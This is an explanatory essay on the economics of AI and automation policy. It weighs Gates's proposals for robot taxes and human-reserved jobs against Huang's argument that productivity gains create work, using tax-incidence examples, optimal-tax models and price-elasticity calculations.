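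The gap disappears if workers bear the whole payroll tax through lower pay. An employer with $50,000 to spend on the job would then pay a salary of about $46,450, and the tax would take up the rest. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, says economists generally assume that most of the tax falls on workers. That is plausible for a tax that has existed for decades, since wages have had time to adjust, but less so for minimum-wage workers, whose pay cannot legally fall. If workers bear four-fifths of the tax, the robot's advantage shrinks to about $600.

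The advantage is also a smaller share of pay for well-paid workers, because the Social Security part of the tax applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings in 2026. An employer pays about $15,800 on a salary of $300,000, or 5.3 percent. Many of the lawyers, doctors and programmers whose jobs worry Gates earn more than that limit.

AI software complicates his complaint further. A company that replaces a bookkeeper with an AI service pays for tokens instead of buying a machine. Even before 2017, it could deduct that bill at once, like rent or wages. Ending immediate expensing would raise the cost of data centers, and perhaps eventually the price of tokens, but it would not change how the customer deducts the bill.

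None of this matters much where machines are much cheaper than people. In Gates's example, a worker earns $20 an hour and the robot that replaces the worker costs $10. The payroll tax adds $1.53 to the worker's hourly cost. If Congress abolished it, the robot would still cost half as much as the worker.

### How heavily the system taxes labor and capital

The comparison so far covers only what the employer pays. Workers also pay tax on their wages, and investors pay tax on what machines earn for them. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo tried to account for all of these taxes and concluded that the tax system does favor automation.

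For labor, they measured the gap between what an employer spends on a worker and what the worker gets after tax. The two halves of the payroll tax come to 15.3 percent, and the average income tax for people below the top 5 percent of earners is about 10 percent. The total is 25.5 percent after a small adjustment for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at less than their cost. Counting the public benefits that people lose when they take a job raises the total to 33.5 percent.

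For capital, they measured the gap between what a machine earns for the company and what the company's investors keep. For equipment and software, this gap was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous write-offs explain about half of the decline. The 2020 revision of *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) estimates a lower effective rate of 1.8 percent on robots after the same law.

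Expensing explains how these rates can be so low when companies pay 21 percent on their profits. Suppose a $100 machine brings in $110 a year later, and investors require a return of at least 10 percent. Deducting the full price immediately saves the company $21 in tax, so it puts in only $79 of its own money. A year later it pays 21 percent of the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is a 10 percent return on $79. The tax has not reduced the return, so it gives the company no reason to reject the machine. If the machine brings in $150 instead, the government collects $31.50 after giving up $21 the year before, which gives it a share of the unusually high profit.

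Michel denies that this amounts to a subsidy, since wages get the same deduction. He adds that expensing only shifts tax into later years, and that Acemoglu and colleagues found a low rate largely because they failed to account for this. The economist Eric Zwick raised a similar concern in a comment published with their paper, noting that deducting early is worth little when interest rates are low, so expensing should not have changed the effective rate much.

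Michel's own figures show a rough balance between taxes on labor and capital. The Treasury puts the average federal tax on labor at 17 percent, and the top rate on wages is 40.8 percent. Corporate profits are taxed at 21 percent, then at up to 23.8 percent when shareholders receive dividends or sell at a gain, for a combined rate of up to about 40 percent. *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson's paper for the Tax Foundation, cites estimates by economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that labor taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018.

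The top rate on corporate profits applies to rich investors who hold shares directly, but most shares are no longer held that way. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, American households and the nonprofits that serve them held only 37 percent of corporate shares directly in 2018. Funds and accounts that pay no further tax held most of the rest.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different tax rates. The tax on an investment that barely pays for itself matters most to a company deciding whether to buy one more machine, and under expensing that tax is close to zero. The average tax on all profits is much higher, and it matters more to a government asking whether the owners of successful AI companies pay their share. Gates's complaint is about the company's decision, and Acemoglu and colleagues support him on this point, since they find that the United States taxes labor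 too heavily and equipment too lightly.

Borrowing can increase the tax advantage of machines over workers. A company can deduct interest on its loans, and if it also deducts the machine's full cost immediately, the effective tax on a debt-financed purchase can fall below zero. Michel calls the employer's payroll tax the only significant asymmetry left, but that overlooks the effect of borrowing.

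### Why economists usually leave machines untaxed

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should not tax the goods businesses use to make other goods, even if every other tax it could use does some harm. Taxing these inputs pushes companies into wasteful choices, which is also the reason for exempting businesses from a token tax. Since a robot is an input, their theorem implies that the best robot tax is zero.

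The theorem holds only if the government has enough other taxes. In particular, the government must be able to tax different kinds of workers at different rates, even when they earn the same income. No real income tax does this, and Rebelo and colleagues based their case for a robot tax on that limitation.

They divide work into routine jobs, which robots can take over, and non-routine jobs, which robots make more productive. As robots get cheaper, pay rises for non-routine workers and falls for routine workers. A government could respond by giving money to people with low incomes, but it sees only what people earn, not what they could earn. Suppose a routine worker makes $50,000 by working 2,000 hours at $25 an hour. An engineer on $100 an hour could make the same amount in 500 hours and collect the same help. More generous help would give engineers more reason to cut their hours. A tax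 on robots narrows the difference in hourly pay. If it reduced the engineer's pay to $80 an hour, the engineer would have to work 625 hours to match the routine worker's income. Cutting hours would then be less attractive, so the government could afford to give more help.

Rebelo and colleagues then extend their model over time. People choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. Older routine workers chose before robots became cheap, so helping them does not draw anyone into a declining occupation, but too much help for future routine workers would. The best tax in the model is therefore temporary. It is 5.1 percent of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the one after that, and zero once the older workers have retired. An earlier version, which the three economists summarized for VoxEU, had rates of 7, 3 and 1 percent.

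The plan depends on the government keeping its promise to end the tax. At the start of each decade, another group of routine workers would be too old to retrain, and the government would be tempted to extend the tax to help them. If young people expected that, fewer of them would train for non-routine work.

The model fits industrial robots better than it fits AI as Gates describes it. He expects machines to take over non-routine thinking jobs too, which would leave young people with no safe occupation to train for. That would remove the reason for dropping the tax after 30 years. But the case for having the tax at all could also be weaker, because Growiec and colleagues cite evidence that AI, unlike earlier automation, may be reducing wage inequality. If AI mostly lowers the pay of well-paid professionals, taxing it would protect the people who need redistribution least.

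Rebelo and colleagues also reject the argument that a robot tax must replace lost income tax. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so the government has no revenue shortfall to cover.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid most assumptions about which jobs robots can do. They start from estimates of how industrial robots changed wages at each level of the American income distribution. They then ask whether the government would have money left over if it introduced a small robot tax and adjusted income tax to keep people at every level as well off as before. With this approach, they don't have to decide how much equality is worth. They find efficient taxes of between 3.78 and 6.42 percent. Their earlier draft, Costinot and Werning (2018), had a range of 1 to 3.7 percent, which Dizikes (2022) reported for MIT News in *Should we tax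 robots?*

In the same article, Werning said that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". Costinot added that the tax might fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would have less effect on inequality. Both conclusions rest on data on factory robots. The wage estimates cover the United States from 1990 to 2007, when adding one robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. The model also assumes competitive labor markets, so it captures lower wages better than long unemployment.

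Acemoglu and colleagues arrive at a higher rate, 10.15 percent, by a different argument. They argue that taxes and other frictions already keep employment too low. Suppose a job costs an employer $100 a day, of which $25.50 is tax. A machine that does the work for $95 saves the employer $5, but if the worker finds no other job, the government loses the $25.50. They call this "so-so automation" because it displaces people without making production much cheaper. Their tax would stop companies from adopting machines that cut the cost of a task by less than about 10 percent, but companies would still adopt a machine that did the work for $50. In their model, the tax raises employment by 1.14 percent.

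They would prefer to correct the taxes on labor and capital instead. The best combination in their model is an 18 percent tax on labor and a 27 percent tax on capital, which raises employment by 4 percent and needs no automation tax. The gain in well-being is much smaller, equivalent to a 0.38 percent increase in consumption, because people who work more have less free time.

These results depend heavily on how much less people save and invest when the government taxes capital. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital falls by 0.65 percent when the share of returns that investors keep falls by 1 percent. Zwick pointed to estimates ten times as large. The economist Robert Hall argued that if the supply were extremely responsive, the best capital tax would be about 10 percent, which is what the United States charged on equipment in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the best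 studies find a response of about 0.7 percent, but he agreed that the evidence is noisy.

The best tax also depends on the period considered. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, found that the best robot tax is zero because the harm from lower investment eventually outweighs the benefit of redistribution. They compared economies that had already settled into a new long-run state. Rebelo and colleagues also find that the best tax is zero in the long run, but their case for a tax concerns the decades before that, when displaced workers are still of working age.

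Gates's "vicious cycle", in which each company automates because its rivals do, suggests another reason for a tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which workers who lose their jobs buy less, and the lost sales are spread across all companies. If ten equal companies share a market and one of them automates a job, removing $100 of spending, that company loses $10 of sales and its rivals lose the other $90. A tax of $90 on each automated job would make the company take the whole loss into account. The argument assumes that nothing else replaces the lost spending, but lower prices, purchases by the companies' owners or lower interest rates could make up much of it.

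*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers a future in which AI systems run companies by themselves, and compares taxing them to harvesting a resource that grows. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the right rate depends on how much people prefer income today to income later.

### Deciding what counts as a robot

Tax officials need a definition of a robot that they can apply to an invoice, whereas economists can define one by its effect on workers. Rebelo and colleagues use the word for anything that replaces routine workers and helps the rest, which includes a lot of ordinary software.

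American tax law sorts equipment by type and by how long it lasts. The economist Lawrence Katz observed, in another comment on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, that one can't tell from these categories whether a purchase will replace anyone. The same program can help one accounting firm serve more clients and let another dismiss half its staff. Even the effect of a single kind of machine can be hard to predict. Watson gives the example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers in each American bank branch. Banks then opened more branches, which offset the losses.

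Katz gives the example of self-driving trucks. They might replace long-haul drivers while saving little money, which would make them a good target for the tax. Or they might cut transport costs so much that new markets open for perishable goods and local crafts, creating jobs in short-haul trucking and logistics. While the trucks were still new, a tax official would have to guess which would happen.

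A narrow legal definition, such as one limited to programmable mechanical arms, would be easier to apply but also easier to avoid, because companies would buy machines that did the same work but fell outside it. Zwick points out that something similar already happens with immediate expensing, a much simpler rule. Consultants help companies relabel parts of new buildings as equipment so that they can deduct them sooner, and these consultants now have their own professional society and code of ethics. He expects an automation tax to create a lot of work for accountants.

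The problem is worse for the tax that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend, which they distinguish from a robot tax. It would apply only to tasks that people still do nearly as well as machines. Where machines are far better, Acemoglu and colleagues would often subsidize the machines. The same robot could therefore be taxed in one factory and subsidized in another. In the discussion of the paper, Acemoglu conceded that the tax's practicality needed more thought. If it proved unworkable, he said, the government could reduce the tax advantages of capital and cut payroll taxes instead.

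Irwin and colleagues list five existing proposals for a robot tax, three of which don't require a definition of a robot: a higher corporate tax, a reform of payroll taxes, and heavier taxes on the gains of people who profit from automation. The other two are a levy on layoffs caused by automation and an end to deductions for automation equipment. The levy would require officials to establish why each person lost their job, and it would miss new companies that used machines from the start instead of hiring staff.

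### The dispute of 2017

Gates first proposed a tax on robots in February 2017, in an interview with Kevin Delaney, the editor of the news site Quartz. According to Delaney (2017), he wanted the tax to slow the spread of automation, at least temporarily, and to pay for other work, such as looking after the elderly or helping children in schools. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) quotes his example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. If a robot does the same job, Gates said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level."

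Taken literally, this would be a far heavier tax than any in the economic models. Income tax at 10 percent and both halves of the payroll tax come to about $12,650 a year on a $50,000 salary. Rebelo and colleagues' highest rate would add a one-time $2,550 to the price of a $50,000 robot. Gates has not named a rate in 2026, but he says a tax would slow the move away from human labor only "a little," which suggests a tax closer to the $2,550.

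Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, replied in 2017 that Gates was "seriously astray" and that his tax risked becoming "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, agreed with Gates that automation called for new thinking about taxes but thought a robot tax would be bad policy "based on the data we currently have". He argued that under such a tax companies would buy fewer robots and the economy would grow more slowly, and that where robots make workers more productive, companies would also hire fewer people and raise wages less. Huang's argument that AI creates jobs rests on much the same idea, and its strength depends on what happens to employment at companies that automate.

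Also in 2017, South Korea decided to cut a tax credit for automation equipment by up to two percentage points. This is often called the first robot tax, though it only made a subsidy smaller. The credit had let companies subtract between 3 and 7 percent of their spending on the equipment from their tax bills, depending on their size. On a $50,000 machine, the change would cost a company at most $1,000. Faivre and Cen mention a study suggesting that the policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs, but the change was too small to show what a substantial tax would do. Policymakers in the European Union considered a robot tax at about the same time but did not adopt one.

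### The price of a little inefficiency

Gates now accepts his critics' point that the tax would cause some inefficiency. But he writes that they are "not considering the broader value of work for individuals and society", and that faster innovation will make it possible to "afford a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". The economic models do mostly leave out this broader value, but whether his argument succeeds depends on what happens to people after a machine takes their jobs.

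Suppose a machine saves an employer $5,000 a year by replacing someone who earned $50,000. If that person never works again, the government loses about $12,750 a year in taxes, at Acemoglu and colleagues' rate. It also pays about $4,900 a year more in benefits and other support, according to an estimate for 2010 to 2016 by Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Summers himself. The public would lose more than three times what the employer gained, even before counting any harm to the worker's family or town, so blocking the machine would be well worth it. But if the worker finds a similar job within two months, the public loses about $2,900 once, while the machine keeps saving $5,000 every year. Gates's defense of the tax therefore depends on his forecast about jobs. If Huang is right that displaced workers will find plenty of new jobs, the tax would reduce efficiency for very little benefit.

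The tax must also change employers' decisions without causing much inefficiency, which is possible only where people and machines cost nearly the same. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a robot costs $10, the tax would have to more than double the robot's price before the employer kept the worker. Society would then pay about $10 more for every hour of that work, or $20,000 a year for a full-time job. If robots become as cheap as Gates expects, a modest tax will raise some money but save few jobs, and he will have to argue for a large inefficiency to save more.

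Gates also needs a reason to prefer the tax to cheaper ways of keeping people employed. Katz suggests subsidizing the wages of workers whose jobs are most at risk, which would help them compete with machines without requiring anyone to define a robot. Cutting the employer's payroll tax would have a similar effect and would remove the incentive to automate that he complains about. But Social Security and Medicare depend on that money, so Congress would have to replace it.

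## Jobs reserved for people

Under a tax on robots or tokens, an employer can still replace a worker if the machine is cheap enough. Gates would prohibit this for the jobs he calls Human Reserved, however well or cheaply a machine could do them.

Gates's idea of reserving some jobs for people came partly from watching the caregivers who looked after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, a translated set of extracts from his essay, Gates (2026) recalls that the caregivers knew when his father was hungry, even when he could not tell them. Gates thinks no robot should have done that work, even if one could have.

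Gates compares reserving jobs for people to creating nature reserves, where people leave the land undeveloped "because the loss would be too great", as Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates calls for some jobs to be 'Human Reserved'* quotes him. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) contrasts this with the usual argument for keeping a "human in the loop", which is that a person should supervise an AI system because it still makes mistakes. That argument gets weaker as the systems improve, while Gates's would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

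The comparison is less helpful on cost. Once the government has protected a forest, it needs little from anyone, but a reserved job lasts only if someone is willing to do it and someone is willing to pay for it every year, even though a machine would be cheaper.

### How the protection would work

Some of the protection would be permanent. Gates told Axios that the rest would be for workers who can't realistically start a new career, such as factory workers nearing retirement. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay, he also suggests phasing AI into some occupations over years or decades. For instance, a law might let machines do a tenth of an occupation's work at first and raise the share each year, so that most of the decline in jobs came from people retiring.

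In education and mental health care, Gates expects a person to be in charge and to use AI to do more. An AI system could show a teacher where a whole class is struggling and free up time for individual pupils. He also describes software from Viz.ai that checks scans for strokes and other emergencies and helps medical teams coordinate care. Nearly 2,000 American hospitals use it.

A mixed arrangement protects a profession but not every job in it. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils and 40 teachers, one for every 25 pupils. If AI lets each teacher teach 40 pupils equally well, the school needs only 25 teachers, even with a person in charge of every class. The law would also have to limit class sizes to keep all 40 teachers employed.

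### Human contact and livelihoods

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates gave The New York Times two reasons for reserving a job: the role is deeply personal, or the people who do it are unlikely to find other work.

The personal reason covers child care, the care of people like Gates's father, and telling a patient that a disease is incurable, which Gates thinks a robot should never do. Jury service, another of his examples, is a little different. A defendant may not want comfort from a jury, but many people would think it wrong for anyone except fellow citizens to decide guilt. Reserving jury service for people also wouldn't protect anyone's livelihood, since jurors serve briefly and for little pay.

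People who value human care can often pay for it, so this reason doesn't always call for a law. A law is easier to justify when someone else makes the choice. A hospital decides who delivers a diagnosis, and an insurer or public program may decide what kind of care it covers. Without a law, rich patients might get nurses while poor patients got robots. But a government could prevent that by paying for human care for anyone who wants it, and patients could still choose a machine, as some might for help with bathing.

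Gates's main example of protecting a livelihood is a 55-year-old construction worker. He writes that you can't tell such a person to work in elder care and "expect them to find it fulfilling". This is a problem for his own plan, because the case for reserving jobs for people is clearest in care work, which may not suit those who lose their jobs elsewhere.

Protecting the construction worker until retirement at 67 would take 12 years. If the law reserved the whole trade for people for that long, 20-year-olds might join it and lose that protection at 32. Rebelo and colleagues' temporary robot tax has a similar weakness. The law could instead protect only workers already in the trade, by forbidding their employers to replace them. But a new company without such workers could then automate from the start and take customers from those employers. Gates expects start-ups to adopt the technology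 if established companies do not.

Huang did not mention reserved work in the published parts of his Fox interview. If he is right about jobs, fewer people will need their old ones protected, although a 55-year-old might still struggle to move into a new one. The argument for reserving jobs to preserve human contact does not depend on either man's forecast, since someone could expect AI to create millions of jobs and still want a person to deliver a terminal diagnosis.

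### At most 40 percent

Gates has tried to estimate how many jobs a society could reserve for people. He told Axios that "in a very extreme form of it" he could imagine reserving 40 percent initially, and he found even that figure harder to reach than he had expected. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 40 percent would be about 64 million jobs. Employers would be free to automate the other 96 million, though they would not necessarily automate them all.

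He worked on the problem with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and considered shorter workdays and earlier retirement as ways to spread the remaining work, according to GeekWire. Neither outlet gives his calculation. As an illustration, suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and society reserves 1,200 of those 4,000 hours for people. Those hours would fill 30 full-time jobs, or 40 jobs of 30 hours each. Earlier retirement would help by reducing the number of people who want a job.

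With the shorter week, each worker would earn a quarter less at the same hourly wage. If weekly pay stayed the same, each hour of work would cost the employer a third more, which would widen the cost gap between the person and the machine.

Gates presents 40 percent as the limit of an extreme version, not as a target. The share also seems likely to shrink from there, because some of the protection would be temporary. Even at 40 percent, most jobs would be outside the reserve, so he still needs the taxes, the retraining and the safety net.

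### A ban compared with a tax

Suppose a person can do a task for $100. The table compares a $20 tax on using a machine for that task with a ban on using one.

| Cost of the machine | Employer's choice under a $20 tax | Extra cost of using a person under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | Keeps the person | $10 |
| $70 | Buys the machine | $30 |
| $30 | Buys the machine | $70 |

The tax protects the job only while the machine saves less than $20. Once the saving is larger, the employer automates and the government collects $20, which it can spend on the displaced worker. The ban protects the job no matter how much the machine would save, but it raises no money and costs more as machines get cheaper. If the machine's cost fell to $5, the ban would force someone to spend an extra $95 each time.

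A tax therefore makes more sense where society would accept automation for a large enough saving, and a ban where no realistic saving would justify it. Gates's view of the terminal diagnosis fits a ban, since he doesn't suggest that a cheaper robot would change his mind. Construction fits a tax better because the worker's loss, though serious, is limited, and money can make up for some of it.

Suppose a builder costs $60,000 a year and a machine could do the same work for $25,000. Banning the machine would cost the builder's customers $35,000 a year. If the government allowed the machine and collected the whole saving, it could pay the builder $35,000 a year not to work. If the machine's cost fell to $5,000, the government could pay the builder $55,000, almost the old salary. Cheaper machines strengthen the case for paying displaced workers instead of protecting their jobs.

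Gates would reply that work also gives people dignity and social connection. He cites research suggesting that factory closures contribute to deaths from opioid overdoses in parts of the United States. This is a good reason to take job losses seriously. But workers at a closed factory lose their wages as well as their work, so the research does not show how they would have fared if someone had replaced their income.

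### Who pays for a reserved service

Suppose an elderly woman needs 40 hours of care a week. A human caregiver costs $30 an hour and a robot would cost $12. If the law reserves the work for people, her care costs $1,200 a week instead of $480, a difference of about $37,000 a year.

If her family pays, it must find that money or buy less care. The $480 that would have paid for a full week of robot care buys only 16 hours of care from a person. If a public program pays, taxpayers cover the cost. If a care home must provide the care at a fixed price, its owners earn less, or it tries to hold down caregivers' wages.

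In the first case, the ban works like a tax on people who need care, many of whom are old, ill or poor. The government could cover the difference with money from a token tax, which would spread the cost among everyone who uses AI. Covering the difference for this one woman would require the revenue from a 3 percent tax on about $1.25 million of AI sales.

The extra spending does some good, because it pays a caregiver who might otherwise have no job, and the woman may get better care. But if the caregiver could easily find other work, society would also lose that work. Reserving care for people would do particular harm in countries that already have too few caregivers. Gates accepts that countries will choose differently. The National (2026) quotes him as saying that Japan, with a shrinking workforce and too few young people to look after the old, "may welcome a care-giving robot".

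### Laws that already require a person

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that resembles the mixed arrangement Gates wants for mental health care. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids companies to offer therapy by AI and forbids therapists to let AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in their place. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and for treatment suggestions that they review. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. State officials said the law would protect patients and therapists' jobs, and Gates gives the same two reasons for reserving work for people.

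Illinois, like most states, was already short of therapists, so for now the law is more likely to limit the supply of cheap help than to save many jobs, although it also keeps patients away from bad advice. The law reserves the profession for people, but it doesn't stop anyone from discussing their problems with a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as therapy.

New Jersey has banned self-service gas since 1949, so attendants must pump it. Its lawmakers cited fire safety, but the ban survived long after self-service became normal in most of the country, preserving a job that has almost disappeared elsewhere. If an attendant costs $20 an hour and pumps 200 gallons an hour, the service adds 10 cents to the price of a gallon. Price differences between states don't reliably show this effect, because fuel taxes also differ. For many years gas was cheaper in New Jersey than in neighboring states,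 despite the attendants, because the state taxed it less.

Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023, when it let stations across the state offer self-service. Stations in the more populous counties must still provide attendants for at least half of their pumps, which gives drivers a choice and keeps some of the jobs. The long life of both bans suggests that a protection Gates intended to be temporary could be hard to end, since the workers and customers who benefited would have reason to defend it.

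China has reserved some relationships, rather than jobs, for people. According to Gates, its rules generally restrict AI companion apps and prohibit minors from having virtual relatives or artificial romantic partners. He does not propose copying these rules, but they rest on the same idea as his objection to a robot delivering bad news, which is that a machine may be able to play a role that society doesn't want it to have.

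### Choosing the jobs and enforcing the rules

Gates says he does not know who should decide which jobs to reserve, what criteria they should use, or how to stop companies from cheating. He writes that these questions "will need to be worked out in public", and he wants elected officials, educators, health workers and community leaders to take part.

A public process might not protect the people who most need it. Doctors and lawyers have strong professional bodies and already largely decide who may do their work. Older construction workers and bookkeepers may have less influence, and the customers who would pay higher prices are rarely organized. Even a well-organized group can fail to win protection. With strong backing from the Teamsters union, California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed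 both.

Cheating would be easiest to detect where the person has to be physically present. Anyone can see whether a gas station has an attendant. It is much harder to tell whether a therapist has thought about a treatment plan or just approved what an AI system wrote. One therapist who clicked "approve" 500 times a day might satisfy a rule that a person must be in charge. A stricter rule could limit the number of patients per therapist, but inspectors would need accurate records of who treated whom, and the limit would remove some of the benefit of using AI.

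### Competitors abroad

Gates also asks what would happen to trade if one country let robots make a product and another did not, but he has no answer yet. The problem is greatest for the manufacturing workers he would protect until they retire. Suppose an American factory that reserves its jobs for people makes a chair for $100, and an automated foreign factory makes one for $60. Stores will import the foreign chair unless the government bans it or adds a tariff of about $40, and either measure would make American customers pay for the protection. A tariff would not help the American factory sell chairs abroad, where they would still compete with the $60 one.

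Child care, elder care and jury service face little of this competition, because they have to happen where the child, the patient or the court is. A country could reserve them for people even if no other country did. Construction is partly protected for the same reason, although builders could import whole sections of a house from an automated factory.

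## Whether more productive companies hire more people

Gates wants taxes on AI and some jobs reserved for people because he expects companies to use AI to employ fewer people. Huang expects most companies to use it to grow, and to hire more people as they do. Who is right depends mainly on how much more customers buy when AI makes things cheaper, and on how much of the extra work still needs a person.

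### Tasks, jobs and new ideas

Huang had made this argument many times before he replied to Gates, most fully in a conversation at a Milken Institute conference in May 2026, *Leading in the Age of AI*. He separates the purpose of a job from the tasks in it. A radiologist's tasks include studying medical scans, but the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease and help treat patients. Huang says his own tasks are typing and talking, and that he works harder than ever even though AI can now do both.

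He then argues that people freed from one task will find plenty of other work. At an event in July 2026, he said that hospitals have a backlog of patients and companies have a backlog of ideas (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*). His other main example is software, where he says pessimists assume the world needs a fixed amount of code, perhaps a billion lines a day, when "we need a trillion" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*).

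Huang allows for exceptions. He told the Milken audience that some jobs are "just basically the task", such as answering a restaurant's phone. He thinks the person who used to take reservations can look after customers instead, though the restaurant might decide it needs one fewer person.

Huang's argument depends on people continuing to have new ideas and to want more work done. "If the world runs out of ideas, then productivity gains translates to job loss," he told CNN in July 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs*). At the Milken conference, he conceded that automation would make more and more people unemployed if humanity only wanted today's work done. He considers this very unlikely because there is so much suffering to relieve and so much that people still want to create.

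The difference between a job and its tasks explains why an occupation may survive, but not how many people it will employ. If AI takes over half of each radiologist's work and the number of patients stays the same, a hospital needs half as many radiologists.

So Huang's argument holds only if companies have ideas for new products and services, customers are willing to pay for them, and companies need people to provide them.

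### How much more customers have to buy

Suppose 100 accountants each prepare 10 tax returns a week, or 1,000 in total. They charge $200 a return, and their pay is the only cost. AI then lets each accountant prepare 20 a week, which halves the cost of a return, and competition pushes the price down to $100. If customers still want only 1,000 returns a week, 50 accountants can prepare them. All 100 keep their jobs only if customers buy 2,000.

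Economists measure this response by the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price raises sales from 1,000 returns to about 1,414, enough work for 71 accountants. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to about 2,828, enough work for 141.

In the general formula, *A* is the factor by which productivity is multiplied (2 if productivity doubles), and *ε* is the elasticity.

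1. The price falls to 1/*A* of what it was.
2. Customers buy *A*^*ε* times as much.
3. Each worker produces *A* times as much, so employment is multiplied by *A*^*ε* ÷ *A*, or *A*^(*ε* − 1).

Employment therefore grows when the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, and the change is greater when productivity rises more. In most experiments in real workplaces, AI has raised productivity on the tasks studied by 15 to 30 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The table compares a gain of 30 percent with much larger ones.

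| Elasticity | Productivity rises 30% | Productivity doubles | Productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% fewer jobs | 29% fewer jobs | 68% fewer jobs |
| 1 | No change | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 14% more jobs | 41% more jobs | 216% more jobs |

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects demand for professional services to be elastic. Ma reports that Slok compares these services to coal, which Britain burned more of after steam engines became more efficient. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*. Slok thinks cheaper legal, consulting and financial services will likewise lead to more firms and more workers in those fields.

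An industry can add jobs for decades and then start to lose them. When most people owned few clothes, cheaper cloth led them to buy much more. Once their wardrobes were full, further price cuts had less effect on how much they bought. In a 2017 article for Fortune, James Bessen, an economist at Boston University who has studied this pattern, opposed Gates's first proposal for a robot tax. He argued that computer automation was increasing employment in most industries, but also pointed out that the United States had about 500,000 steelworkers in the 1950s and 100,000 by 2017.

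Huang's appeal to history has the same weakness. "It is the case that productivity creates more jobs," he told Fox News in June 2026. Over the past two centuries that has been true of whole economies, but not of some industries, such as steel.

### Other costs, profits and spending elsewhere

The formula assumes that the price falls as fast as the cost of labor, but part of the price usually covers other costs. Suppose half of the $200 price of a tax return pays for rent, software and insurance, and those costs stay the same. Doubling the accountants' productivity then lowers the price only to $150. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy just 54 percent more returns, and the number of accountants falls by 23 percent. Keeping all 100 accountants would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

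Companies might also keep the savings. If there were little competition, the accountants' employer could keep charging $200, sell the same 1,000 returns and employ 50 people. Huang says that companies invest higher profits in growth, and many do, but they need something new to sell. The employer would need a new idea, perhaps a financial planning service, to occupy the other 50 accountants. If it cut the price and the elasticity were 0.5, the new service would need to occupy only 29.

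Job losses in one industry can also lead to jobs in another. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers' weekly spending on tax returns falls from $200,000 to about $141,000, which leaves them about $59,000 to spend on other things. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, notes that people who become richer may not buy more cars or fridges but will probably want more health care. If customers spend some of their savings on health care, there could be more jobs for nurses even as there are fewer for accountants.

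This supports Huang's forecast of net job creation better than his claim about companies does, because the forecast could come true even if most companies that adopted AI employed fewer people. It is less reassuring for the accountants, who may be unable or unwilling to become nurses. It also depends on people still doing the work in the industries where customers spend the money they save.

### When AI can do the new work

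Gates objects that AI may do that work too. In the accounting example with an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 1,828 more returns. If AI can prepare all of these without an accountant, people handle only the original 1,000, and 50 of the 100 accountants lose their jobs even though sales have nearly tripled. To keep all 100 employed, accountants must take part in at least 1,000 of the additional returns, or 55 percent.

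The comparison with coal also depends on this point. More efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal because they could not run without it. When railways switched to diesel, cheaper transport no longer helped coal miners. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the Jevons paradox benefits workers only if customers buy more when prices fall and the automated tasks still need human skills alongside them.

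That paper illustrates the second condition with an economy in which technology and human skill both contribute to output. If technology becomes twice as efficient but cannot easily replace human skill, output rises by only a third, because human work limits it. The more easily technology can replace human skill, the more output rises and the less employers need workers.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI competes with people for new positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple formula predicts more jobs. It rises by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 points at 8, the last of which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI does about a third of the work in all three cases. It fills new positions if companies can grow fast enough and otherwise takes over existing ones.

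With an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent price cut would raise sales by more than half, which few industries could expect. So the simulation suggests that if AI can also do the new jobs, Huang's argument requires demand to be much more responsive to price than the simple formula implies.

In the simulation, about 22 fewer people have work at an elasticity of 1.5. Companies lay people off, but they or other companies rehire most of them, and reduced hiring accounts for 13 of the 22 lost jobs. Layoff figures alone would therefore miss much of the effect.

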